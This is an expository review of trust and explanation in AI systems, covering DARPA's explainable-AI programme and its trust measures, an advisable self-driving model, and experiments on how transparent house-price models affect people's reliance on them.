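# Trust in explainable AI systems: what users need to know about structure, function, behaviour and failure modes

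## Trust, reliance and what a user can know about an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a system produced a particular output or how it works in general. The field grew along with machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from example data, and people often can't read those rules. Much of the research aims to help users judge when to follow a system's output.

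An example from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which launched a large research programme on explainable AI in 2017, shows what this judgement involves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for would-be contractors, describes an analyst searching a huge collection of images and video. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flags items of interest, such as a clip of two trucks loading cargo. The analyst must then decide which flags to pursue and which to dismiss as false alarms. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) notes that false alarms are common with such algorithms, as is concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the patterns the system learned stop holding. Reading the code wouldn't help the analyst, because DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence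 (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the intended user as a domain expert with no expertise in AI. Checking every image by hand would defeat the purpose of having a classifier.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The analyst's trust in the classifier is separate from what the analyst does with a flag and from whether the classifier deserves to be followed. The usual starting point is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Vulnerability is essential to the definition because the question of trust would not arise if the analyst's mistakes had no consequences. An analyst who reports a false alarm wastes other people's time, and one who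 dismisses a true flag misses the event.

Reliance is behaviour, as when the analyst pursues an item because the classifier flagged it or, less visibly, leaves the unflagged images unopened. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. The chain can break at several points. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one study of a vehicle navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, where they were more confident, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Users' behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust a system.

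Some researchers instead define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions. The standard citation is a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. *Trust Us* reconciles this definition with trust as an attitude. In its account, a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk, and the intention results. The same analyst, with the same opinion of the classifier, might follow a flag when a mistake wastes an hour but refuse when it could send a patrol to the wrong place.

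A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be trusted with a given task, whether or not anyone trusts it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust and trustworthiness "entirely disentangled", since people can trust a bad system and ignore a good one. They reserve "reliance" for dependence on things to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool. Lee and See's sense of the word is more useful for the analyst's problem, because the good or harm comes from the act of following or dismissing a flag.

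### Appropriate trust

Appropriate trust is high where the system is competent and low where it is not. Without it, users make two kinds of error. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See, who use the older terms misuse and disuse, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

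A user can trust a system the right amount overall and still rely on it wrongly in particular cases. Suppose the analyst's classifier is right about 95 per cent of daytime images and 60 per cent of night-time ones, and the collection holds equal numbers of both. It is then right about 78 per cent of the time. An analyst who trusts every flag to that degree will follow too many flags at night and dismiss too many by day. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and capability, resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The analyst here lacks a sense of the competence envelope, the range of cases within which the system performs well.

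More trust is therefore not always better. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Similarly, one goal of DARPA's programme was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes be the better choice if people can tell when to rely on it.

### Performance, process and purpose

What could the analyst's trust rest on? Lee and See sort the evidence under three headings, drawn from earlier work by Lee and Moray.

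Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability and predictability. For the analyst, this means how many earlier flags were real. Process is how the automation operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. A classifier that recognises loading by the position of the vehicles has a better process than one that recognises it by the paving of loading bays. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the present use is one they intended. A tool built for satellite photographs may work poorly on video from a phone.

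People use one kind of information about a system to infer another. A good record suggests a sound process, and knowing the designer's intent gives some idea of what performance to expect. Lee and See argue that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be robust, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly. For example, an analyst who knows only that last month's flags were good has little reason to keep trusting the system after a bad week. However, much of the evidence for this comes from studies of trust between people, so applying it to machines is partly an inference.

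Explanation matters most under the heading of process. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) observes that research on explanation generally assumes users must understand a system before they can trust it. It argues that this assumption may be incomplete, because people may also need trust precisely where explanation is difficult. Two decades earlier, Lee and See had similarly argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that trust often grows out of interaction and experience rather than technical understanding. Such trust is not necessarily appropriate, because experience can mislead users, particularly if the cases so far have been easy.

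### Contracts and warranted trust

To ask whether someone trusts a classifier, we need to specify what they trust it to do. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as a contract, a stated or implied commitment about how the system will function. On their account, a person trusts an AI system when they perceive it as able to keep a particular contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. The analyst might trust the classifier to flag mostly real events, to miss few events, and to work equally well in different regions. These are separate contracts, so a classifier can keep the first while breaking the other two.

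Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the point with a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation shows which types of case it tends to get right and which it tends to get wrong, the user can anticipate which answers to accept, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. They conclude that trusting a model's correctness means trusting that the patterns separating its correct cases from its incorrect ones are available to the user. For the analyst, a mediocre classifier with well-understood errors may be more useful than a somewhat better one whose errors seem random.

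Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at keeping its contract. If an analyst trusts a system because of its attractive interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because damage to the model would leave the interface, and therefore the trust, unchanged. The interface can still be some evidence of quality, since well-funded products often have both good interfaces and good models. Jacovi and colleagues cite a clinical study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Distrust can also be warranted, when a system's real inability to keep the contract causes it, and they believe warranted distrust is what allows people to use an imperfect system at all.

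Based on this definition, researchers could measure users' trust, secretly degrade or improve the model, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. But users need enough cases and feedback to notice the alteration, so if their trust doesn't change, it could be unwarranted or the trial could have been too short. Jacovi and colleagues consider methods for distinguishing warranted from unwarranted trust underdeveloped.

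They describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the system actually reached its output and that reasoning fits the user's prior idea of good reasoning. Both conditions are necessary. A small decision tree is easy to read, but a layperson with no idea how an expert would decide gains nothing from reading it. The analyst, who has firm views on what loading looks like, is better placed to judge the system's reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from outward evidence such as test results, a record in use or an expert's opinion, and it is warranted only to the extent that the cases in the evaluation resemble the cases to come.

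### What a user can know

A mental model is what a user believes about how a system works, what it will do and where it fails. Every user has one, even if it is sketchy or wrong. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) consider it promising to study these models by asking people to predict the AI's output and interviewing them afterwards.

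Explanations shape a user's mental model of the system at two levels. A local explanation gives the reason for one decision, for example that an image was flagged because two trucks stand tail to tail with their doors open. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for example that vehicle position strongly affects its decisions and time of day has no effect. Either kind can be persuasive but false. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output.

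Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system's design, data, tests and limits, whether in technical papers or in standard documents such as model cards, which set out a model's performance. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cautions that a user may fail to understand a system even when its algorithms are visible. Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly under stated conditions. If a system was tested on daytime images, the analyst can infer little from the result about how it performs at night.

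The content of a mental model falls under four headings. The examples in the table are invented, but an analyst could plausibly need each one.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example for the analyst's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The system's parts and how they connect, including its training data | A neural network, trained mostly on daytime pictures of ports, passes a score to a filter that raises a flag above a set threshold |
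| Function | What the system and its parts are for | The classifier shortlists images for human review; it does not confirm that loading took place |
| Behaviour | What the system does with given inputs | Two trucks tail to tail produce a flag; the same trucks ten metres apart do not |
| Failure mode | A recurring way in which the system goes wrong | Trucks parked close together overnight repeatedly produce a "loading" flag |

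The terms structure, behaviour and function come from engineering design, where the computer scientist Ashok Goel and others developed them into a way of describing devices. *Structure, Behavior and Function of Complex Systems* (Goel, Rugaber and Vattam, 2009) defines structure as a device's components, the substances they contain and the connections among them. A function specifies the conditions before and after the device does its work, and refers to the behaviour that achieves it. Behaviour is the step-by-step chain of causes inside the device. For example, an office door's function is to open and close, and its structure includes the hinges that join it to the wall. Its behaviour is that a push on the handle creates a turning force about the hinges, which makes the door swing. The scheme grew out of B. Chandrasekaran's work on explaining and diagnosing devices in the early 1980s. At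 about the same time, Jens Rasmussen used a similar scheme to help operators troubleshoot systems as large as power plants.

Goel and colleagues use "behaviour" to mean what happens inside the device. Anyone can follow that in a door, but in a large neural network the internal process involves a vast number of calculations. The word's everyday meaning, what the system outwardly does, is more useful to the analyst and is the one used in the table.

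Goel's group later applied a related scheme to Skillsync, an AI system that matches companies' training needs with college courses. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) models the system's tasks, methods and knowledge so that a question-answering program can explain it. Fifteen prospective users in five focus groups raised 52 questions. Sixteen were about the tasks, ten were about how the system carries them out, and the rest were about vocabulary, data, inferences and context. None of the researchers' categories covers how Skillsync goes wrong. This is weak evidence about what users want, since the researchers derived the categories from their own scheme and asked for questions about using the interface, but it does show how a description of a working system can leave out its failures.

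Failure modes are therefore an addition to the scheme, taken from reliability engineering. Electropedia, the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the example of a valve that does not open. The concept depends on function, and IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), a standard for finding such faults systematically, starts from how an item might fail to perform its function. If the classifier flags two parked trucks, this is an error when its function is to find loading but a success when its function is to find trucks. Roberts, Stone and Tumer (2002), in work for NASA, combined the two kinds of description by mapping failure modes to components described by their function. Knowing about failure modes is useful to users because they can work around a fault they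 know about, and Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know of the fault beforehand.

A failure mode is a way in which a system errs, whereas an edge case is an unusual input at or beyond the limit of what the system handles well. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a person pictured in an advertisement on a cab for a real person. The picture is the edge case, and treating pictures of people as people is the failure mode. Either can occur without the other. The analyst's classifier may correctly identify a truck half buried in snow, yet misclassify ordinary parked trucks every night.

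The cab example is labelled a "corner case", but usage of the term varies. *Edge case* (2022), from the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, defines an edge case as a single "rare but plausible" value within a scenario and a corner case as a combination of such values. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman, whose definition appears in Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), defines corner cases as combinations of normal operating values, so not all of them are edge cases. What counts as an edge case also depends on the design of the system, including its sensors, according to notes from a 2021 workshop (Connected Automated Driving, 2021). This matters more to a user than the terminology. An analyst who changes classifiers, for example, cannot assume that the old list of difficult images still applies.

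## How the DARPA programme defined and measured user trust

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme around users who, like the image analyst, depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and need to know the reasons for them. In Gunning's 2016 briefing, the goal was for these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Managing a system includes choosing which tasks to give it and when to step in, so the goal covers reliance as well as trust. Researchers can easily ask users how much they trust a system, but it is harder to find out whether users trust it in the right cases, and the programme's measures only partly solved that problem.

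### Six questions from the user

Gunning's briefing summed up the user's problem in six questions addressed to the system. The answer to each involves one or more of the system's structure, function, behaviour and failure modes.

| User's question | Kind of knowledge | What the image analyst would want to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Behaviour, in one case | Which features of this clip led to the flag |
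| Why not something else? | Behaviour, in one case | Why the label was "loading" and not "parked" |
| When do you succeed? | Behaviour, across many cases | Which kinds of image usually produce correct flags |
| When do you fail? | Failure modes | That trucks parked close together at night cause false alarms |
| When can I trust you? | Behaviour, failure modes and function | Whether tonight's images, and tonight's task, suit the classifier |
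| How do I correct an error? | Failure modes and structure | Whether to raise the threshold or add night-time training pictures |

The analyst could answer the first two questions from a local explanation. The next two concern the competence envelope, and the analyst could answer them only with a global explanation, test results or experience of many cases, including mistakes. The answer to the fifth depends on the answers to the others.

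None of the six questions directly covers the system's purpose, and its structure matters only when something needs fixing. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a fuller list, written for the programme. Its ten questions include how the system works, what it achieves and how to avoid its failure modes.

The role of error correction in the programme was uncertain from the start. In the briefing's future system, the user's sixth question, about correcting errors, becomes the statement "I know why you erred", but a user can know why a system erred without knowing how to correct it. Gunning qualified the aim of conveying how to correct mistakes with "perhaps" and listed correctability as an "extra credit" measure.

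### Problem areas, strategies and teams

The programme had two problem areas, data analytics, which included the analyst's task, and autonomy. In the autonomy area, an operator sends an autonomous system such as a drone on a series of simulated missions. The system explains its behaviour in a review after each mission, and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted these explanations to cover high-level decisions, not the fine control of motors. According to DARPA's web page for the programme, *explainable artificial intelligence*, the two areas covered two branches of machine learning and two military needs. Intelligence analysis involved a classification problem, and autonomous systems involved a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

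The analyst judges one flag at a time and can look at the image before acting, while the operator commits to a whole mission in advance. An account of the last mission is therefore useful to the operator only if it helps predict the next one.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", meaning a sketch of the supposed trade-off and not a plot of measurements. The programme pursued three strategies for improving explanations without losing much accuracy:

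- Deep explanation alters neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise, or produce a reason along with the answer, such as that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown.
- Interpretable models use methods whose structure people can follow more easily, such as models of cause and effect.
- Model induction experiments on an existing system, often from the outside, and infers a simpler model that approximates it.

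These strategies differ in how much assurance they offer that an explanation is faithful. An induced model approximates the original system, so an explanation based on it may cite a reason the system did not use. Gunning and Aha also mention training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the first one used. Its sentence about the woodpecker could describe the bird correctly but be unrelated to the classification. With a suitable interpretable model, the user can inspect the reasoning that produced the output.

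Eleven teams from universities and companies built the systems. Three worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone. Gunning's briefing required each team to include specialists in human-computer interaction and machine learning, and gave the expected spending as $800,000 to $2 million a year per team. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led a twelfth team, which studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator and prepared a framework for the experiments with IHMC's help, but the developers designed and ran their own user studies.

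### From explanation to performance

Gunning and Aha argue that automatic tests cannot establish how good an AI system's explanations are, because that depends on whether they help people. The programme therefore needed experiments with users, and IHMC supplied a model of what should happen in them.

Hoffman and colleagues, the IHMC team, hypothesise a chain of effects. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the system. The system then makes recommendations and explains them. If the explanations are good and the user finds them satisfying, the mental model improves. A better mental model leads to better performance and to appropriate trust, which replaces whatever trust or mistrust the user began with. Appropriate trust then allows appropriate use. Any of these links could fail, so each step needs its own measure. For example, a satisfying explanation might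 leave the user with a false mental model of the system.

**Goodness** is the quality of an explanation as judged before anyone uses it. The judges should be researchers who did not build the system. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the team's work, gives them seven yes-or-no items, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it conveys how reliable the tool is. None of the items covers whether the explanation is faithful.

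**Satisfaction** is how users themselves judge an explanation after working with the system. On the 2018 scale, users rate from one to five how much they agree with eight statements, such as that the explanation seems complete or is useful to their goals. The team asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether the proposed items belonged on such a scale, and most items had broad support. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technologies such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. This difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and cluttered as well as partly wrong, so the test doesn't establish that users would give a lower rating to a fluent, detailed explanation that happened to be false.

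A user's mental model of the system is harder to observe. Researchers can ask users to think aloud, draw a diagram of the system, find mistakes in a description of it, or predict its output and explain why. They can also ask users to imagine when the system might give wrong answers, which comes closest to testing knowledge of failure modes. Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method because the results can disagree. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it.

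Researchers can score a user's mental model by breaking an expert's account into separate claims and counting how many appear in the user's account. The team's example, an explanation of cruise control, contains six claims, so a user who mentions three has a half-complete model by this measure. The score depends on what the expert included, so an analyst who has noticed that parked trucks cause false alarms gets no credit if the expert described only how the classifier works.

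The team also suggested recording why users ask for an explanation. Its checklist of reasons includes surprise at the system's action, which reveals a gap between what the user expected and what the system did. Explanations can also discourage users from asking questions, for instance by giving them too much detail, and so leave a flawed mental model in place.

Performance has several parts. One is success at the task, such as the number of images an analyst classifies correctly in an hour. Another is how well the user predicts the system's output in both typical and unusual cases. A third is how well the person and system work together, including how easily the user can correct the system and how many practice cases people need to reach a set standard. Researchers could use the number of practice cases to compare quite different systems.

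Performance is much easier to score than the mental model, but Hoffman and colleagues would allow it as a substitute only after a study of perhaps 10 or 12 people has confirmed that the two are correlated. The 2023 article also objects to relying on prediction in particular, because users who can always predict what the AI will do may not need it.

### Measuring trust

The IHMC team reviewed existing trust questionnaires, most of which researchers had written for other kinds of automation. Hoffman and colleagues write that a scale needs at least two questions, one on whether the user trusts the machine's outputs and one on whether the user would follow its advice. These correspond to trust and reliance, although the second question records only what people expect to do.

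The scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has eight statements, again with five levels of agreement. Users say whether they are confident in the tool, find its outputs predictable, can count on it to be correct all the time and feel safe relying on it. They also say whether it works quickly, whether it outperforms a novice, whether they are wary of it and whether they like using it to make decisions. Many of the items come from a scale that Cahour and Forzy developed in research on cruise control. Hoffman and colleagues advise waiting until people have had considerable experience with a system before using the scale.

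A high score on this scale means that the user trusts the tool a great deal, whether or not that trust is appropriate. For example, an analyst who strongly agrees that a fallible classifier is correct all the time trusts it too much, but this answer raises the score. The total score also hides mixed attitudes. The IHMC team regards these as normal, since people can trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others.

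Gunning and Aha give a more demanding definition of the programme's trust measure, as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. To test that ability, researchers have to include cases in which the system is wrong and record what users do in each. Suppose that, with explanations, the analyst follows 90 per cent of correct flags instead of 80, but also 60 per cent of false alarms instead of 30. The analyst's trust score might well rise, despite their having become worse at telling correct flags from false alarms.

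One item in the 2018 satisfaction scale covered whether an explanation let users judge when they should and should not trust the tool. The 2023 version, which has seven statements, omits this item. Even with it, the scale would have recorded only whether users believed they could make that judgement.

The team's other main recommendation was to measure trust repeatedly. Researchers had usually given their questionnaires once, at the end of an experiment, as though trust settled at a fixed level. Hoffman and colleagues describe how it might change over time. A sceptical user hears a good explanation and comes to trust the system justifiably. The system then makes a mistake no human would make, and the user starts to doubt everything it does, including what it does well. Further explanation and experience may bring the user back to appropriate trust. A single questionnaire would measure this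 user's trust at only one of these stages, so two experiments that ended at different stages could reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

They suggest putting a few items to users after individual recommendations or explanations, with the full scale midway and at the end. *Measures for explainable AI* criticises the idea of calibration, which it attributes to Lee and See, for assuming that trust moves towards one stable, ideal value. It also acknowledges that frequent questionnaires burden participants. According to research the article describes, people may need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust a system. If so, much of the change in trust happens early, and a measurement taken only at the end would miss it.

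### Four experimental conditions

The evaluation framework included four conditions, which Gunning and Aha describe:

- Users work with the explainable system but receive no explanations.
- Users receive an explanation for every recommendation, decision or action.
- Users receive partial explanations, with some features removed.
- Users work with a leading system that cannot explain itself.

The first two conditions use the same underlying system, so comparing them isolates the effect of explanation. The third indicates which features of the explanation matter, for example whether the analyst benefits from a highlighted image, a sentence of text or both. The fourth is needed because an explainable system might help its users more than the same system without explanations and still be worse than the best ordinary one, if its designers gave up accuracy to make it explainable.

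Researchers can therefore use this design to find out whether explanations change trust, but to tell whether the change is an improvement, they would also need to analyse the system's correct and incorrect outputs separately.

### What changed during the programme

DARPA originally asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. The team was to check those predictions against the developers' results. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by programme managers and the evaluator, calls this "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, including the chain from explanation to trust. Members of the team later judged the early version of that chain "deficient" as psychology. Their 2023 article adds a second diagram without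 fixed stages, because people often return to an explanation several times and some are not curious enough to seek one.

User studies therefore remained the programme's way to find out whether an explanation works, and Gunning and colleagues still describe them as the gold standard.

DARPA also dropped its plan for common test problems. Under the 2016 plan, developers would test their systems on their own problems in the 18-month first phase and on shared problems in the 30-month second phase. Gunning's briefing had warned bidders against unique problems tailored to each project. According to the retrospective, it soon became clear that exploring many approaches across many subjects would be more valuable. The change made the teams' results harder to compare. If one team's explanations help people answer questions about pictures and another's help them follow a strategy game, the difference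 in results could come from the explanations, the tasks or the participants.

Instead of shared problems, the Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system for the studies. It covered, among other things, the choice of task, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score means a study was well designed, whether or not its explanations helped anyone.

The programme also broadened its view of its users. Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019, distinguishes end users from developers and from policymakers and regulators in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Developers need finer detail because they use explanations to repair a system. For example, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps people detect classifiers trained on deliberately corrupted data. Gunning and colleagues conclude that no single form of explanation suits everyone,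 and compare the problem to a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a review board.

### Results and lessons

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so worked on their own, many on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies therefore provide much evidence about people in general, but less about the experts the programme had in mind, such as analysts. Online workers sorting pictures for a small payment don't have an analyst's knowledge or reasons to fear a mistake.

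Turek's slides list six lessons from these studies:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give them.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the user to need help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable for edge cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting explanations can reduce performance.
- Measures can change over time.
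- Letting users advise a system raises trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The slides give no effect sizes for these lessons. The page that lists them cites one source, an evaluation report from May 2019, two years before the programme ended. The lessons therefore indicate the direction of the effects but not their size or consistency.

The lesson about wrong outputs matters most to the analyst, and it seems reasonable. An analyst who would have followed a correct flag anyway gains nothing from the explanation, but an explanation may help the analyst dismiss a false one. It may reveal, for example, that the classifier responded to the paving of a loading bay rather than to any loading. However, a plausible but unfaithful explanation could make a false alarm more convincing, and a brief summary cannot show how often that happened.

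Other lessons describe when explanations don't help. If the analyst can see at a glance that two men are lifting crates into a truck, an explanation only adds reading time. Users may also like explanations that don't improve their decisions, so preference is weak evidence of benefit. Another lesson, that measurements change over time, supports IHMC's advice to repeat them.

Gunning and Aha mention earlier studies by the research institute SRI International in which explanations substantially improved users' performance, and experiments at Rutgers University in which explanations helped people calibrate their trust in predictions about familiar images. They give no figures for either. Turek's slides also mention, in a single line, a Rutgers study with radiologists.

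One test produced clear figures but involved no users. A team including researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation methods to check whether the evidence behind a classification resembled the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. Turek reports that this raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. These modest gains are evidence against the programme's starting assumption that explainability must reduce accuracy.

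### Advice and trust at Berkeley

*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) presents a driving model that learns from human advice as well as from recorded driving. The advice consists of rules that link an observation to an action, such as slowing down when the road is wet. While driving, the model describes the scene in words, turns the description into a command and plans the car's path to match. It can also display the parts of the image that influenced it. An earlier model, described in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), accepted short pieces of advice, but someone had to supply them during the drive. The newer model can apply the rules it learned in training by itself, and it still accepts advice during the drive.

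The rules improved the model's driving on recorded journeys. Kim and colleagues compared its planned path over the next three seconds with the path a human driver took. With the car's speed as an additional input, adding the rules cut the median error from 1.35 metres to 0.81. A better method of recognising objects reduced it further, to 0.65.

To study trust, the researchers moved the model to a driving simulator and tested it at a red light, at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking. It failed to stop at the red light in the rain and at the stop marking. When they gave it the missing observation, that the light was red or that there was a stop sign, the failure rate fell.

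Twenty people rated their trust in the system from one to five. The study compared trust when people saw only how the car behaved, when they also saw its visual and written explanations, and when they saw the behaviour and explanations both before and after the model received advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the model accept advice raised it much more. Kim and colleagues call this second increase significant, but the paper charts the ratings without reporting a statistical test.

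The comparison does not show why trust increased. People who saw the model take advice also saw it stop at lights and signs it had previously missed. They may have trusted it more because it took advice, because it drove better or because they now understood what had gone wrong. If better driving was the reason, the extra trust was at least partly warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, since the system had improved. If the reason was that people felt they could influence the car, trust might have risen just as much even if the advice had not changed its driving. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding one group that sees the model acknowledge advice without driving any better, and another that sees it improve without advice.

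The ratings are also weak evidence of whether people would rely on the car. The judges were watching a simulation, so they faced no consequences if the car ran a red light, and they never had to decide whether to take the wheel. The advice also depended on someone noticing what the model had missed. A passenger who must point out red lights in the rain cannot safely stop watching the road, even if the car's response to advice increases their trust.

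## Structure and function: what disclosure of a system's design tells users

The volunteers in the Berkeley driving study learned about the model by watching it drive. Before people use a system, its developer can also give them some knowledge of its structure and function by disclosing how it works and what it is for. They may still not know when to trust it, and a large set of experiments on house prices suggests that knowing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

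### Workings, training data and intended use

Transparency can mean disclosing a system's internal workings, its training data or its intended use, and each tells a user something different.

Internal workings are the calculations that turn an input into an output. Suppose the image analyst's classifier gave two points for each truck and three for each open door, and flagged any image that scored seven or more. The analyst could work out the score by hand and would see that the time of day does not affect it. The analyst could not do this for a large neural network.

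Knowing what data a system was trained on helps users guess where it is likely to be weak. If the developer collected mostly daytime pictures of ports, the analyst has reason to be careful with night-time images and with railway yards. Professionals often want this information, but it supports only a guess. The classifier might work well on images of railway yards because trucks look much the same everywhere, or fail in ports because someone labelled the training pictures carelessly.

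Intended use covers what the designers built the system to do, for whom and in what conditions. A developer who wants a shortlist for human review may set a low threshold for flags, accepting many false alarms so that the system misses few real events. An analyst who doesn't know this may take each flag as confirmation and act on too many. The developer can state the purpose in a sentence or two, and the analyst needs no technical training to use it. However, the system may still serve that purpose poorly.

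### Clear and opaque models of house prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested what people gain from seeing a model's internal workings. Across four experiments, they recruited 3,800 members of the public in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

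The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those two features and their weights but also used six more, such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

Some participants had a clear model, which displayed its weights, and others had an opaque one, which displayed only its prediction. Each model used either two or eight features, which made four groups, and the first two experiments added a fifth group with no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. For typical apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model,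 not from the quality of its advice.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price each time, and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers chose the last two apartments to make the model fail. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. In the invented apartment, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price.

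People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so the weights improved their mental models. But on typical apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the opaque eight-feature model. On average, people would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it.

Seeing the weights made people's estimates worse on the invented apartment, where the right response was to mark the price down. People with clear models marked it down less than people with opaque ones. On the real two-bathroom apartment, the groups departed from the model by similar amounts, but people with clear models ended up further from the actual price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one, though they did worse on typical apartments.

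In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were about a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the opaque eight-feature model, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment, so it is weak evidence that transparency raises trust. Still, a researcher who had used only a questionnaire in the first experiment would have credited the clear model with a benefit that did not affect people's decisions.

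| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of a clear model on correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at a tenth of the original level | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

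The second experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people, and the results were nearly the same. The third used another measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model again had about the same influence, as did the opaque model when the researchers labelled it a "human expert". This time, people with clear models corrected mistakes as well as everyone else.

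Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, participants had studied each apartment before they saw the model, which gave them a chance to notice the extra bathrooms. Another possible cause was the guessing step in the first two experiments. People who could accurately guess the model's inflated figure may have stayed close to that guess when they gave their own estimate.

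The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and the clear model still did harm, so those guesses cannot be the whole cause. Some participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among them there was no significant difference between the clear and opaque models. This fits the theory that the weights overloaded people with information. But the message also showed people which two features to look at, which comes close to telling them the failure mode.

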